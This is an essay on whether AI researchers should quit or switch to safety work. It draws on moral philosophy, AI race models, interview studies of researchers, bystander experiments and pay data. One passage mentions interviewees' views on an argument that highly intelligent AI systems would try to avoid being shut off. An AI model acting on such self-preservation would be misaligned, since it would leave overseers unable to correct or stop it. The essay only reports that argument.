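The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973 (abridged in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he has small children and he can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

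Utilitarians, who judge an act by how much well-being results from it, will tell George to take the job. Williams objects to their treating this answer as obvious. Under their theory, George is as responsible for what his rival does as for what he does himself. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) calls this the doctrine of negative responsibility. Williams thinks that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, and that someone who treats his deepest convictions as one more thing to trade away has lost his integrity.

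If Williams is right, a researcher can reasonably quit even when she expects quitting to change nothing. But he doesn't claim that George must refuse, so his argument doesn't imply that researchers are wrong to stay.

If George takes the job, he does good by pursuing the research less keenly than his rival would. A pretraining researcher who works as hard as her replacement would, and finishes the same model on the same day, does no such good. Her worry helps only if it changes what she does, for example if she reports dangerous behaviour that a careless replacement would have ignored. The argument is therefore stronger for people who decide whether a model is safe to release than for people who make its training run more efficient.

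### Beans and torturers

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover considers the weapons scientist's excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. He points out that a hired killer or a torturer for the South African police could say the same, since there is always somebody willing to take those jobs. Yet Glover judges acts by their consequences, and he finds the excuse hard to refute on those terms. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he holds that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference, but that acts that seem to make no difference often do.

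Glover begins with people who say that their contribution is too small to matter. He imagines that a hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they return, feeling guilty. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits believe that none of them has harmed anyone, though the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, and calls this the principle of divisibility.

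By this principle, if 20,000 people contribute equally to a 10% chance of human extinction, each one's share is 40,000 expected deaths. That is a good answer to an engineer who says she is only one of thousands, but not to one who says someone else would do her work if she quit.

Glover considers the side effects of taking or refusing weapons work. A scientist who refuses can do something useful instead. A refusal on principle may also slightly lower the standing of such work among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and working as slowly as possible would require constant deception, which is hard to confine to one part of a life. Glover concedes that these effects won't always be enough to justify refusing, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might still do best to take the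 job.

Williams was more sceptical about influence, because he thought George was too little known to set an example and other chemists had probably made up their minds. That may hold for most resignations, but Jacob Coxon's made front-page news, and a researcher who leaves a frontier company today can expect more attention than George could.

Derek Parfit rejected the method of dividing up the harm. According to a summary of his *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), people should ask both what difference an act makes compared with the alternatives and whether it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In his best-known example, retold in the New Statesman, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that turns up the current on all of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. The victims end up in agony, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.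 Parfit's view is that the torturers act wrongly because they harm the victims together.

Unlike Glover's example of the beans, this applies to the replaceable researcher. A company that can easily replace any one member of its pretraining team still can't easily replace half the team in the same month. Each member can truthfully say that her own departure would change nothing, even though a great deal would change if they all left.

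Some philosophers doubt that membership of a harmful group can make an act wrong when the act itself changes nothing. Kagan (2011) explains why such cases are a problem for people who judge acts only by their consequences. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, observes that Parfit relies mainly on intuitions about harms that have more causes than they need. Petersson notes that each act in those cases has some causal connection to the harm, even if it makes no difference to the result. The pretraining researcher's work is also causally connected to any harm the model does, since the model depends on that work. Whether this connection matters morally is disputed. Parfit's argument also assumes that the group is doing harm, and a researcher who thinks AI is a good gamble for humanity will deny that.

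### A race between careful people

Careful people can also end up doing something dangerous because each fears losing to the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

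A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and that none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, at

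s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ raises it, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
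|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, as does a leader that sees a rival close behind. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends only on the size of its lead. Extra teams also increase the danger in every pair of columns here. The exception in the model is a race in which teams know only their own capability and skill matters greatly, because a larger field then makes a weak and reckless team less likely to win.

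Nobody in the model wants a disaster, and every team might prefer that all of them were more careful. But restraint by one team can fail, as with two bitter rivals who know nothing about either team's capability. The figures below follow from the model's assumptions, though Armstrong and colleagues don't calculate them.

| What the two teams do | Chance that the careful team wins | Chance of disaster |
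|---|---|---|
| Both race, at s = 0.5 | neither is fully careful | 50% |
| One secretly switches to complete safety | 12.5% | 44% |
| One switches openly, and its rival adjusts | 33% | 12% |
| Both keep an agreement on complete safety | 50% each | 0% |

A team that holds back in secret loses the race to its rival and barely reduces the danger. Holding back openly works much better if the rival believes the promise, because the rival can then take smaller risks and still win, so it raises its own safety to about 0.82. An agreement is best for both teams, but each would gain slightly by cheating. A team that lowers its safety to 0.82 while the other stays at 1 raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54. If the other team can detect this in time and go back to racing, both payoffs fall to 0.25. A promise to be careful only as long as the rival is careful can therefore hold where an unconditional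 promise would not, provided each side can check on the other.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to a promise by companies to share any extraordinary profits, which should make losing the race less painful.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning in a model of today's companies. They race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. Moving faster improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a disaster anywhere destroys every company's stake.

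If three companies race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If that rule can delay them by no more than a year, the chance is 47%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, not an estimate of the real risk, so the differences between the cases matter more than the figures themselves.

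One company acting alone achieves much less, because its rivals don't slow down as much as it does. If it slows down slightly, their response depends on how large the prize for winning is compared with what each company keeps if it loses. With three companies, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what a loser keeps, and speed up if it is less. With two, the rival always slows down somewhat. Rivals therefore don't necessarily take whatever one company gives up.

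A company that left the race altogether could matter more. In Gan's main case, two racing companies take about 28 months and face a 53% risk, compared with 75% for three. This assumes that the number of companies doesn't affect the danger at a given speed, and that no new company replaces the one that left. An engineer who resigns from one of the three changes almost nothing in this model, because her company is still racing.

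People in a laboratory experiment behaved partly as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game where each chose Safe or Unsafe development every round. Safe moved them forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. A maximum risk of 90% deterred people no more than one of 60%, but they did respond to their opponents. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high after the opponent had done so, and people who fell behind took more risks than people who were ahead.

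The researchers found that pattern in analyses they ran after their planned hypotheses had failed, so it needs to be replicated. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. Still, the results fit the idea that both restraint and recklessness can spread.

### How much one researcher matters

All these models treat a company as a single decision-maker. Whether the pretraining researcher would delay anything by leaving depends on how much people like her contribute to progress.

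In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with only half as much of one of five inputs. Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if the cost of computing had fallen half as far. They ranked researcher effort and progress in algorithms last, but thought both had contributed substantially. The answers varied widely, and suspiciously many people said that halving an input would have prevented either none or all of the progress, so some may have misread the question. The question also treats researcher effort and algorithms as separate inputs, which is odd because researchers invent the algorithms.

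*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It measures the tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a person. Halving the growth of computing power would cut the growth in task length by about 45% if staff numbers kept rising as before, and by 50% if staff growth halved too. On this rough estimate, halving staff growth alone would cut the growth in task length by only about 5%.

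Economists disagree about whether computing power can replace researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and gets opposite answers from two models. In one model, computing power and researchers are close substitutes, so a company could make up for a lost researcher with more computing power. In the other, they are useful only in combination, so losing a researcher has little effect if computing power is scarcer, but could have a large effect if researchers are scarcer.

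AI systems are also taking over part of the work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents could complete without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But agents still fail about three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort multiplies at least 25-fold.

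The claim that a researcher is replaceable is getting stronger for anyone whose job consists of well-defined tasks, but it is weaker for people with more responsibility. OpenAI said in September that people still choose its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Companies also compete fiercely for particular researchers, which would make little sense if the next applicant were just as good.

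A researcher who quits even a routine job probably delays AI progress slightly, even if she is replaced. Suppose her company hires someone from a rival, the rival hires from a university, and the university hires a physicist who would otherwise have stayed in physics. AI research has lost one person and gained one, but the physicist needs time to learn the field, and each vacancy takes time to fill. If the university had left its job empty, the field would have lost a person outright. Nobody has measured the delay from one resignation, and it may be only minutes or hours. Even that could matter to someone who counts every life equally, because the delay would affect eight billion people.

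### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace argued in a December 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that people worried about AI had dismissed a slowdown too quickly. She noted that societies have delayed or avoided many technologies that seemed to offer large benefits, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. She also questioned whether AI is an arms race. If the winner is likely to die along with everyone else, a well-informed competitor would want to stop even if its rivals carried on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

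Geneticists have slowed their own research before. In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Researchers largely complied, and the following year they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. But the field was small, the pause was short, and no large industry yet had money at stake.

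Weapons are a harder test because rivals gain directly from cheating. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The encyclopedia article *Warfare* explains that the protocol still let countries develop and stockpile these weapons and had no means of verification. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy later used mustard gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it too.

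In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. President Nixon announced that the country would not use them even in retaliation, and the government turned weapons facilities over to other research. A treaty banning the weapons followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built a larger programme than before. This history supports both sides of the argument about AI. A great power stopped alone and came to no obvious harm, but its main rival did not stop. The United States could also accept the risk because it still had nuclear weapons.

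AI differs from these cases most in the money involved. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on hopes for AI. No government has deliberately held back a technology on which so much wealth depended. But frontier models need enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. The historical cases therefore show that people can sometimes hold back a useful technology, but they don't settle whether anyone can hold back AI.

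### When believing it makes it true

The belief that the race will go on regardless can help keep it going, because everyone who joins for this reason gives the next person more evidence that it can't be stopped. Elon Musk joined in that belief and added a competitor. In the race model, with maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a fifth team to four raises the chance of disaster from 75% to 80%.

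Racing also makes stopping harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it encourages secrecy and would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy about capabilities can reduce risk, but they warn that it can also interfere with building trust. A conditional agreement also requires ways to check what the other side is doing. Fear of a rival can drive a race even when the rival isn't close behind, as the wartime race with Germany for an atomic bomb showed.

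Glover calls this kind of feedback a spiral. When people lose confidence in a currency, fewer of them buy it, and confidence falls further. Spirals can also run upwards, as when votes for a small party persuade other people that it could win. A resignation or a public refusal might start an upward spiral among researchers, although Glover admits it is hard to know where a spiral starts or how fast it will grow.

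The belief that AI will be built anyway is only partly self-fulfilling. If every researcher at the frontier companies stopped believing it, chips would still get cheaper and somebody might still work out how to build the same systems later. But the belief has more effect on the current pace, because a few companies largely set it. When the head of one of them predicts that the race will continue, the prediction is partly about what that company will do. An ordinary engineer has more excuse for treating the same prediction as a fact, because she is mostly predicting what other people will do.

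She also has little idea how many colleagues would stop if others did. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed the Pacing the Frontier statement, which backs a joint slowdown, but signing it didn't commit them to stop work. A stronger statement would commit them to stop capabilities research once, say, half the researchers at every frontier company had promised the same. Until enough people joined, nobody would have to give up a job, and no company would fall behind a rival. Such a pledge would be hard to enforce, and a company could try to replace the researchers with AI agents, so the pledge would slow research less as those agents became able to do more of it.

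## What researchers answer when asked to work on the risk

The belief that AI will be built anyway doesn't explain why so few researchers work on making it safer. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 machine learning researchers and asked many of them whether they would work on alignment. Most of those who answered said no, including most who agreed that highly intelligent AI could be dangerous.

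### The Gates interviews

According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of the 97 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five came from recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes them as generally more senior people whose opinions about safety seemed especially useful. Each interview took 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom, and Gates paid the participants. The invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety. Very few people replied, which Gates thinks made the sample friendlier than the field. About two-thirds worked only in academia, and 38 were still doctoral students, a stage at which changing subject is relatively easy.

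Gates asked researchers what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates later asked about working on the problem, but the wording varied. Some people were asked "what would motivate you to work on this?" and others were asked what they had already done.

Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, quantified the transcripts by tagging what the researchers said, using tags such as "no" or "interested in long-term safety but". Someone other than Gates read the transcripts and assigned most of the tags. A researcher who said different things at different points could receive several tags.

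Of the 55 people who gave some answer about working on alignment, 30 were tagged "no" at some point, 13 were tagged as conditionally interested, and 3 already worked on it. A few said yes but meant their own nearer-term safety research, which in this study included privacy and fairness. Shermohammed and Gates mostly counted these people as noes in later comparisons, giving 35 noes, 13 interested, 3 already working on alignment, and 4 whose answers fit none of these groups.

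### Their reasons

People who said no mostly felt that the problem wasn't theirs to address. They had other research priorities, interests and skills, or held a position that led them to other work. Some thought they were too far from the forefront of research on the risk to be a good fit. Others wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first.

Almost all of the 13 interested people said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. A specialist in computer vision, for example, could start right away on a defined problem that uses computer vision, but not on "alignment" as a whole.

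Shermohammed and Gates don't list hopelessness among the main reasons, which counts a little against the idea that researchers stay away because they think safety work is futile. They remark that many researchers think "other people are on top of this" and expect governments, leading AI companies or society in general to have rules and safety measures that keep things under control. This is the closest the interviews come to diffusion of responsibility, but it is Shermohammed and Gates's impression, and they don't give a count.

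Gates also asked some interviewees how they would like to change their colleagues' attitudes to AI. Of the 41 who answered, 18 wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety. If those 18 were sticking to their own subjects, that would suggest diffusion of responsibility, but some of them may have been doing safety research themselves.

### Agreeing with the argument

Fifty people gave answers about both the alignment argument and their willingness to work on it.

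| View of the alignment argument | People | Said no | Interested, with conditions | Already working on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted it at some point | 37 | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| Did not accept it | 13 | 69% | 31% | 0% |

Researchers who accepted the argument declined to work on the risk at almost exactly the same rate as those who didn't. If believing in the danger affected what people were willing to work on, those who accepted the argument should have declined less often. On its face, this is good evidence that the belief, even if sincere, didn't affect their decisions.

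The comparison is much weaker than it looks, mainly because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the argument, to avoid frustrating them. Only 13 of the 40 people who didn't accept it gave an answer, compared with 37 of the 55 who accepted it. Those 13 were probably more receptive than the other 27. If everyone who gave no answer would have said no, 22% of those who accepted the argument were interested in working on the risk or already doing so, compared with 10% of those who didn't accept it.

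The numbers are also small. With 13 people, the true rate of refusal among those who didn't accept the argument could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The label "accepted" is loose, covering anyone who ever called the argument valid. Of the 95 people who responded to the argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both in the same conversation. The tagger could see people's other answers, and nobody systematically checked the tags.

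The first row holds up despite these problems. Twenty-five of 37 people who had agreed, at least briefly, that highly intelligent AI would be dangerous didn't want to work on preventing the danger. Many of them could say so without contradicting themselves. A person can think AI is dangerous and still put the chance of extinction far below 10%, and 11 of the interviewees volunteered that other large-scale risks were worse. Timing mattered too. Among the 73 who expected AGI at all, only 32% mentioned a date within 50 years. All three people who already worked on alignment expected AGI within that time, and nobody who thought AGI would never arrive was interested in working on alignment.

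Gates did the interviews nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used GPT-3, a much weaker model, to illustrate recent progress. Someone who wanted examples from existing systems, or who thought AGI was a century away, might well answer differently now.

### Five months later

In July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had led to any new action in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) reported new action.

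So an hour's conversation changed people's views more than three times as often as their actions. Still, 15% is a lot for one conversation with a stranger. The figure is hard to interpret, because "new action" could mean starting a research project or reading a paper, and some people may have said yes to be kind.

No reliable pattern distinguishes the twelve who acted from the rest. Nine of the 47 people who had accepted the alignment argument reported a new action, compared with three of the other 35. But among the 46 who had accepted a second argument, that highly intelligent systems would try to avoid being shut off, five reported a new action, compared with seven of the other 36. Differences like these can easily arise by chance.

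Of the 13 people who had expressed interest, 11 replied to the email, and none had done anything new, while seven of the 28 people who had said no reported a new action. Perhaps "interested, but" was often a polite refusal. The result could also be due to chance. If the interested people had acted at the overall rate of 15%, there would still be about a one in six chance that none of the 11 had done anything new.

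### Bystanders in an emergency

The best-known evidence for diffusion of responsibility comes from experiments on emergencies. In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing, an account that later research has questioned. Commentators blamed apathy and city life, but two psychologists suspected that each witness had held back because there were other witnesses.

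*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested this on students at New York University, most of them women. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life, supposedly with one, two or five other people, whose voices were all recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to choke and beg for help. The intercom carried only one voice at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. Darley and Latané measured how long each student took to leave the room and go into the corridor, where there was an assistant.

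| Other witnesses, as the student believed | Reported before the victim's voice was cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one witness reports in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula from Darley and Latané. If each of n witnesses reports with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the first minute of the seizure, the victim was much less likely to get help with five witnesses than with one. By the end, his chances were about the same, because the larger number of witnesses made up for each person's hesitation.

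Many of the students who didn't report the seizure were visibly concerned, with trembling hands, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still making up their minds about whether to help. Scores on personality tests, including one for social responsibility, didn't predict who helped.

Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other people but denied that this had affected them, although the results show that it had. If people can't tell that the presence of others is holding them back, they won't mention it to an interviewer. So Gates's interviewees might have spoken sincerely about skills and priorities even if diffusion of responsibility was part of what held them back.

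*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). This is roughly the difference between 50% of people helping and 36%, a smaller effect than in the original experiment.

The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. An extreme example is an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those with company did. When he was large and brutal, 44% of those who were alone and 40% of those with company went to help. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* goes further than the 2011 review and treats the effect as absent, or even reversed, in violent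 emergencies.

Diffusion of responsibility could still explain inaction over human extinction, even though nothing is more dangerous. Fischer and colleagues think danger prompts people to act because they recognise a dangerous emergency faster and feel more alarmed by it. A researcher reading about extinction risk at her desk has no such experience. Her situation is closer to that of the 26 out of 65 students who said they hadn't known exactly what was happening.

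### From minutes to careers

Comparing a change of research field to reporting a seizure is risky because the two situations differ. The students had minutes to act and never met the other witnesses, while a researcher has years, can ask colleagues what they think, and can look up how many people work on safety. Fischer and colleagues found a smaller bystander effect when the bystanders weren't strangers. But more time doesn't guarantee a decision. In the seizure experiment, nobody who had waited three minutes ever reported it, and a researcher can easily put the question off for a decade.

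Darley and Latané distinguish between stepping in directly, which often takes skill or strength, and reporting an emergency to someone qualified to deal with it. Their experiment tested only reporting, which anyone can do. Alignment research is more like stepping in directly, and a researcher who lacks the skills for it may be right not to try. The experiment is a better guide to whether researchers sign open letters, write to politicians or raise the subject at work. If diffusion of responsibility is common in the field, it should show up first in how often they do these things.

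The number of helpers a problem needs also matters. For *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and help was more likely when more people were present. On average, about sixteen bystanders were present and fewer than four did anything, which is often enough to calm a fight. Nobody knows how many people it would take to solve alignment, but if it takes several thousand, a large field in which most people hesitate could fall far short.

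The pretraining researcher is helping to build the thing she fears, so she isn't a bystander like the people in these experiments, who faced a harm they hadn't caused. Darley and Latané did suggest that witnesses share the potential blame as well as the duty to help, and an engineer on a large team might feel that she shares the blame for a model in the same way. But the seizure experiment doesn't test that analogy.

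### Diffusion or division of labour

A researcher who leaves safety to others may be specialising. Many of the reasons Gates heard, such as having other skills or being a poor fit, are ones a sensible specialist would give.

In a division of labour, a person can leave a job alone because enough others are doing it, whereas under diffusion of responsibility, a person feels less obliged because others could do it, whether or not they are. The students in the seizure experiment didn't know whether anyone else had acted, but they were slower to respond when they believed there were four other witnesses, who were in fact imaginary.

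By this standard, "other people are on top of this" is a good reason only if it is true. McAleese has published an estimate of about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025, and a researcher who thinks that is enough has a consistent position. But one who has never wondered how many there are is relying on a division of labour that may not exist. Shermohammed and Gates suggest telling such researchers how small and poorly funded the safety community is compared with the groups building AI. Those who kept to their own specialty because they overestimated that community should then become more willing to help.

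An experiment could separate the explanations by giving randomly chosen researchers different facts. Some would learn how many people work on alignment, and others how many have the skills to. The first number should matter to a specialist. If learning the second number made researchers less willing to help, even when they already knew the first, that would be evidence of diffusion of responsibility.

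In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible various groups are for addressing 24 risks from AI. For nearly all of the risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible, and rated governments and other governance bodies similarly. This helps the case of the Bayesian programmer, who belongs to neither group, but weakens that of the pretraining researcher, whose employer develops general-purpose AI.

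She can still pass the responsibility to others inside the company. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) found that some product managers working with generative AI, usually at larger and more specialised organisations, did little about responsible use because they believed other teams were handling it. One, called Peter, said he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Having a safety team encourages the rest of a company's staff to make the same assumption, which may be partly correct. The assumption is wrong if the safety team lacks the people or the authority to do what others suppose it does.

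### Interviews and surveys since ChatGPT

Newer studies address related topics but don't repeat Gates's question. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers, including eleven current or former staff of frontier companies, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers then asked what companies and governments should do about it, but not whether the researchers should change their own work.

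The interviews suggest other reasons for inaction in universities. One participant said that academics who raise such scenarios risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem. Participants at frontier companies, by contrast, said their leaders encouraged them to discuss it. Fear for their reputation, or never having considered the question, could explain why some professors keep quiet, without any need for diffusion or division of labour.

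For many researchers, other dangers come first. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) and asked what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Because the question allowed only one worry, someone who named misinformation could still see a 5% chance of extinction, but they would have a reason to turn down alignment research.

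Interviewees talk about responsibility more directly when the subject is a present-day harm such as bias. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a developer called Divya said that responsibility for bias didn't necessarily lie with any specific group, then added that only developers who know how the data flows through a system can remove the bias. Another developer, Manish, argued that his peers can't blame the data. Developers evidently disagree about their responsibility even for a harm they can already observe.

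Singling out one person in an emergency should counteract diffusion of responsibility, because that person can no longer assume that somebody else will act. The best recent evidence on the effect of personal requests comes from Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to draw experienced machine learning professionals into safety research. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held individual calls with 311 professionals, lasting 37 minutes on average. About half gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety.

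This result is hard to compare with Gates's 15%, although it sounds far more encouraging. Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 people a week and only 2.3% responded, so those who took a call were already unusually willing. Even so, Arkose judged that 46% of the people who came through these emails had known nothing about AI safety beforehand. On the calls, staff also suggested research directions close to each person's expertise and pointed out funding and jobs, which is much of what Gates's interested researchers had said they lacked. Arkose closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. A successor could test whether the request or the practical help made the difference by giving everyone the same list of problems and grants and telephoning only half of them.

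## What it costs to switch to safety work, and whether it would help

Some of the researchers Gates interviewed wanted an incentive before they would work on alignment, perhaps because they thought they would have to give up too much to switch. Others wanted a specific problem, perhaps because they doubted that switching would achieve anything. Pay figures, fellowship applications and a survey of safety experts help to test both explanations.

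### Salaries and shares

If the pretraining researcher moves to safety research, how much she loses depends mainly on whether she changes employer, because frontier companies pay many of their safety researchers as much as they pay colleagues who make models more capable.

In March 2026 Anthropic advertised the same salary range for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) as for *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026), a job that involves turning a pretrained model into the version customers use. OpenAI also offered the same range for its *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) job as for its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* job, on the team behind its reasoning models. Another OpenAI safety job, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, has the same upper limit but starts lower.

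Work on pretraining pays better than safety work. The highest pay is listed in Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026) and OpenAI's *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026), a job preparing the data for large training runs.

| Job | Kind of work | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pretraining | Capabilities | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Anthropic, post-training | Mixed | $350,000–$500,000 |
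| Anthropic, alignment science | Safety | $350,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI, pretraining data | Capabilities | $445,000–$555,000 |
| OpenAI, reasoning | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, misalignment | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment oversight | Safety | $250,000–$445,000 |

The pay premium for pretraining over alignment science seems to have grown. In older Anthropic job advertisements, the top salary was $425,000 for pretraining and $340,000 for alignment science, a difference of $85,000. The difference is now $350,000. The advertised salary ranges cover several levels of seniority, so they don't show what any one person would lose by changing teams, and someone near the bottom of the pretraining range might lose nothing.

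Nonprofits have raised their salaries too. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, offered $286,000 to $503,000 in its *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement, compared with $158,000 to $365,000 in an older one. But nonprofits have no shares to give their staff, and shares make up most of the pay at companies like OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Moving from the middle of Anthropic's pretraining salary range to the middle of METR's would cut a researcher's salary by about $205,000 a year, or about a seventh of that average.

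Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion worth of shares (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though the typical employee probably has far less, since early staff tend to hold the largest stakes.

A researcher who moves to a safety team inside her company would normally keep her shares. So money is a good explanation for why researchers don't leave for a nonprofit, but a weaker one for why they don't transfer from a reasoning team to misalignment research in the same company.

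### An interview question about the share price

Anthropic seems to worry about applicants' motives. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026), every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others recalled a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions but not a full script.

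Two former employees told Axios that the question about shares was not always part of the process. Posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. One poster said they had told the interviewer they would not be happy to see the shares go to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. A source also told Axios that Dario Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

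The candidates' answers are poor evidence of what they would do, because anyone who wants the job can guess which answer Anthropic prefers. Some people pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at leading AI companies. Candidates also answer before they own the shares.

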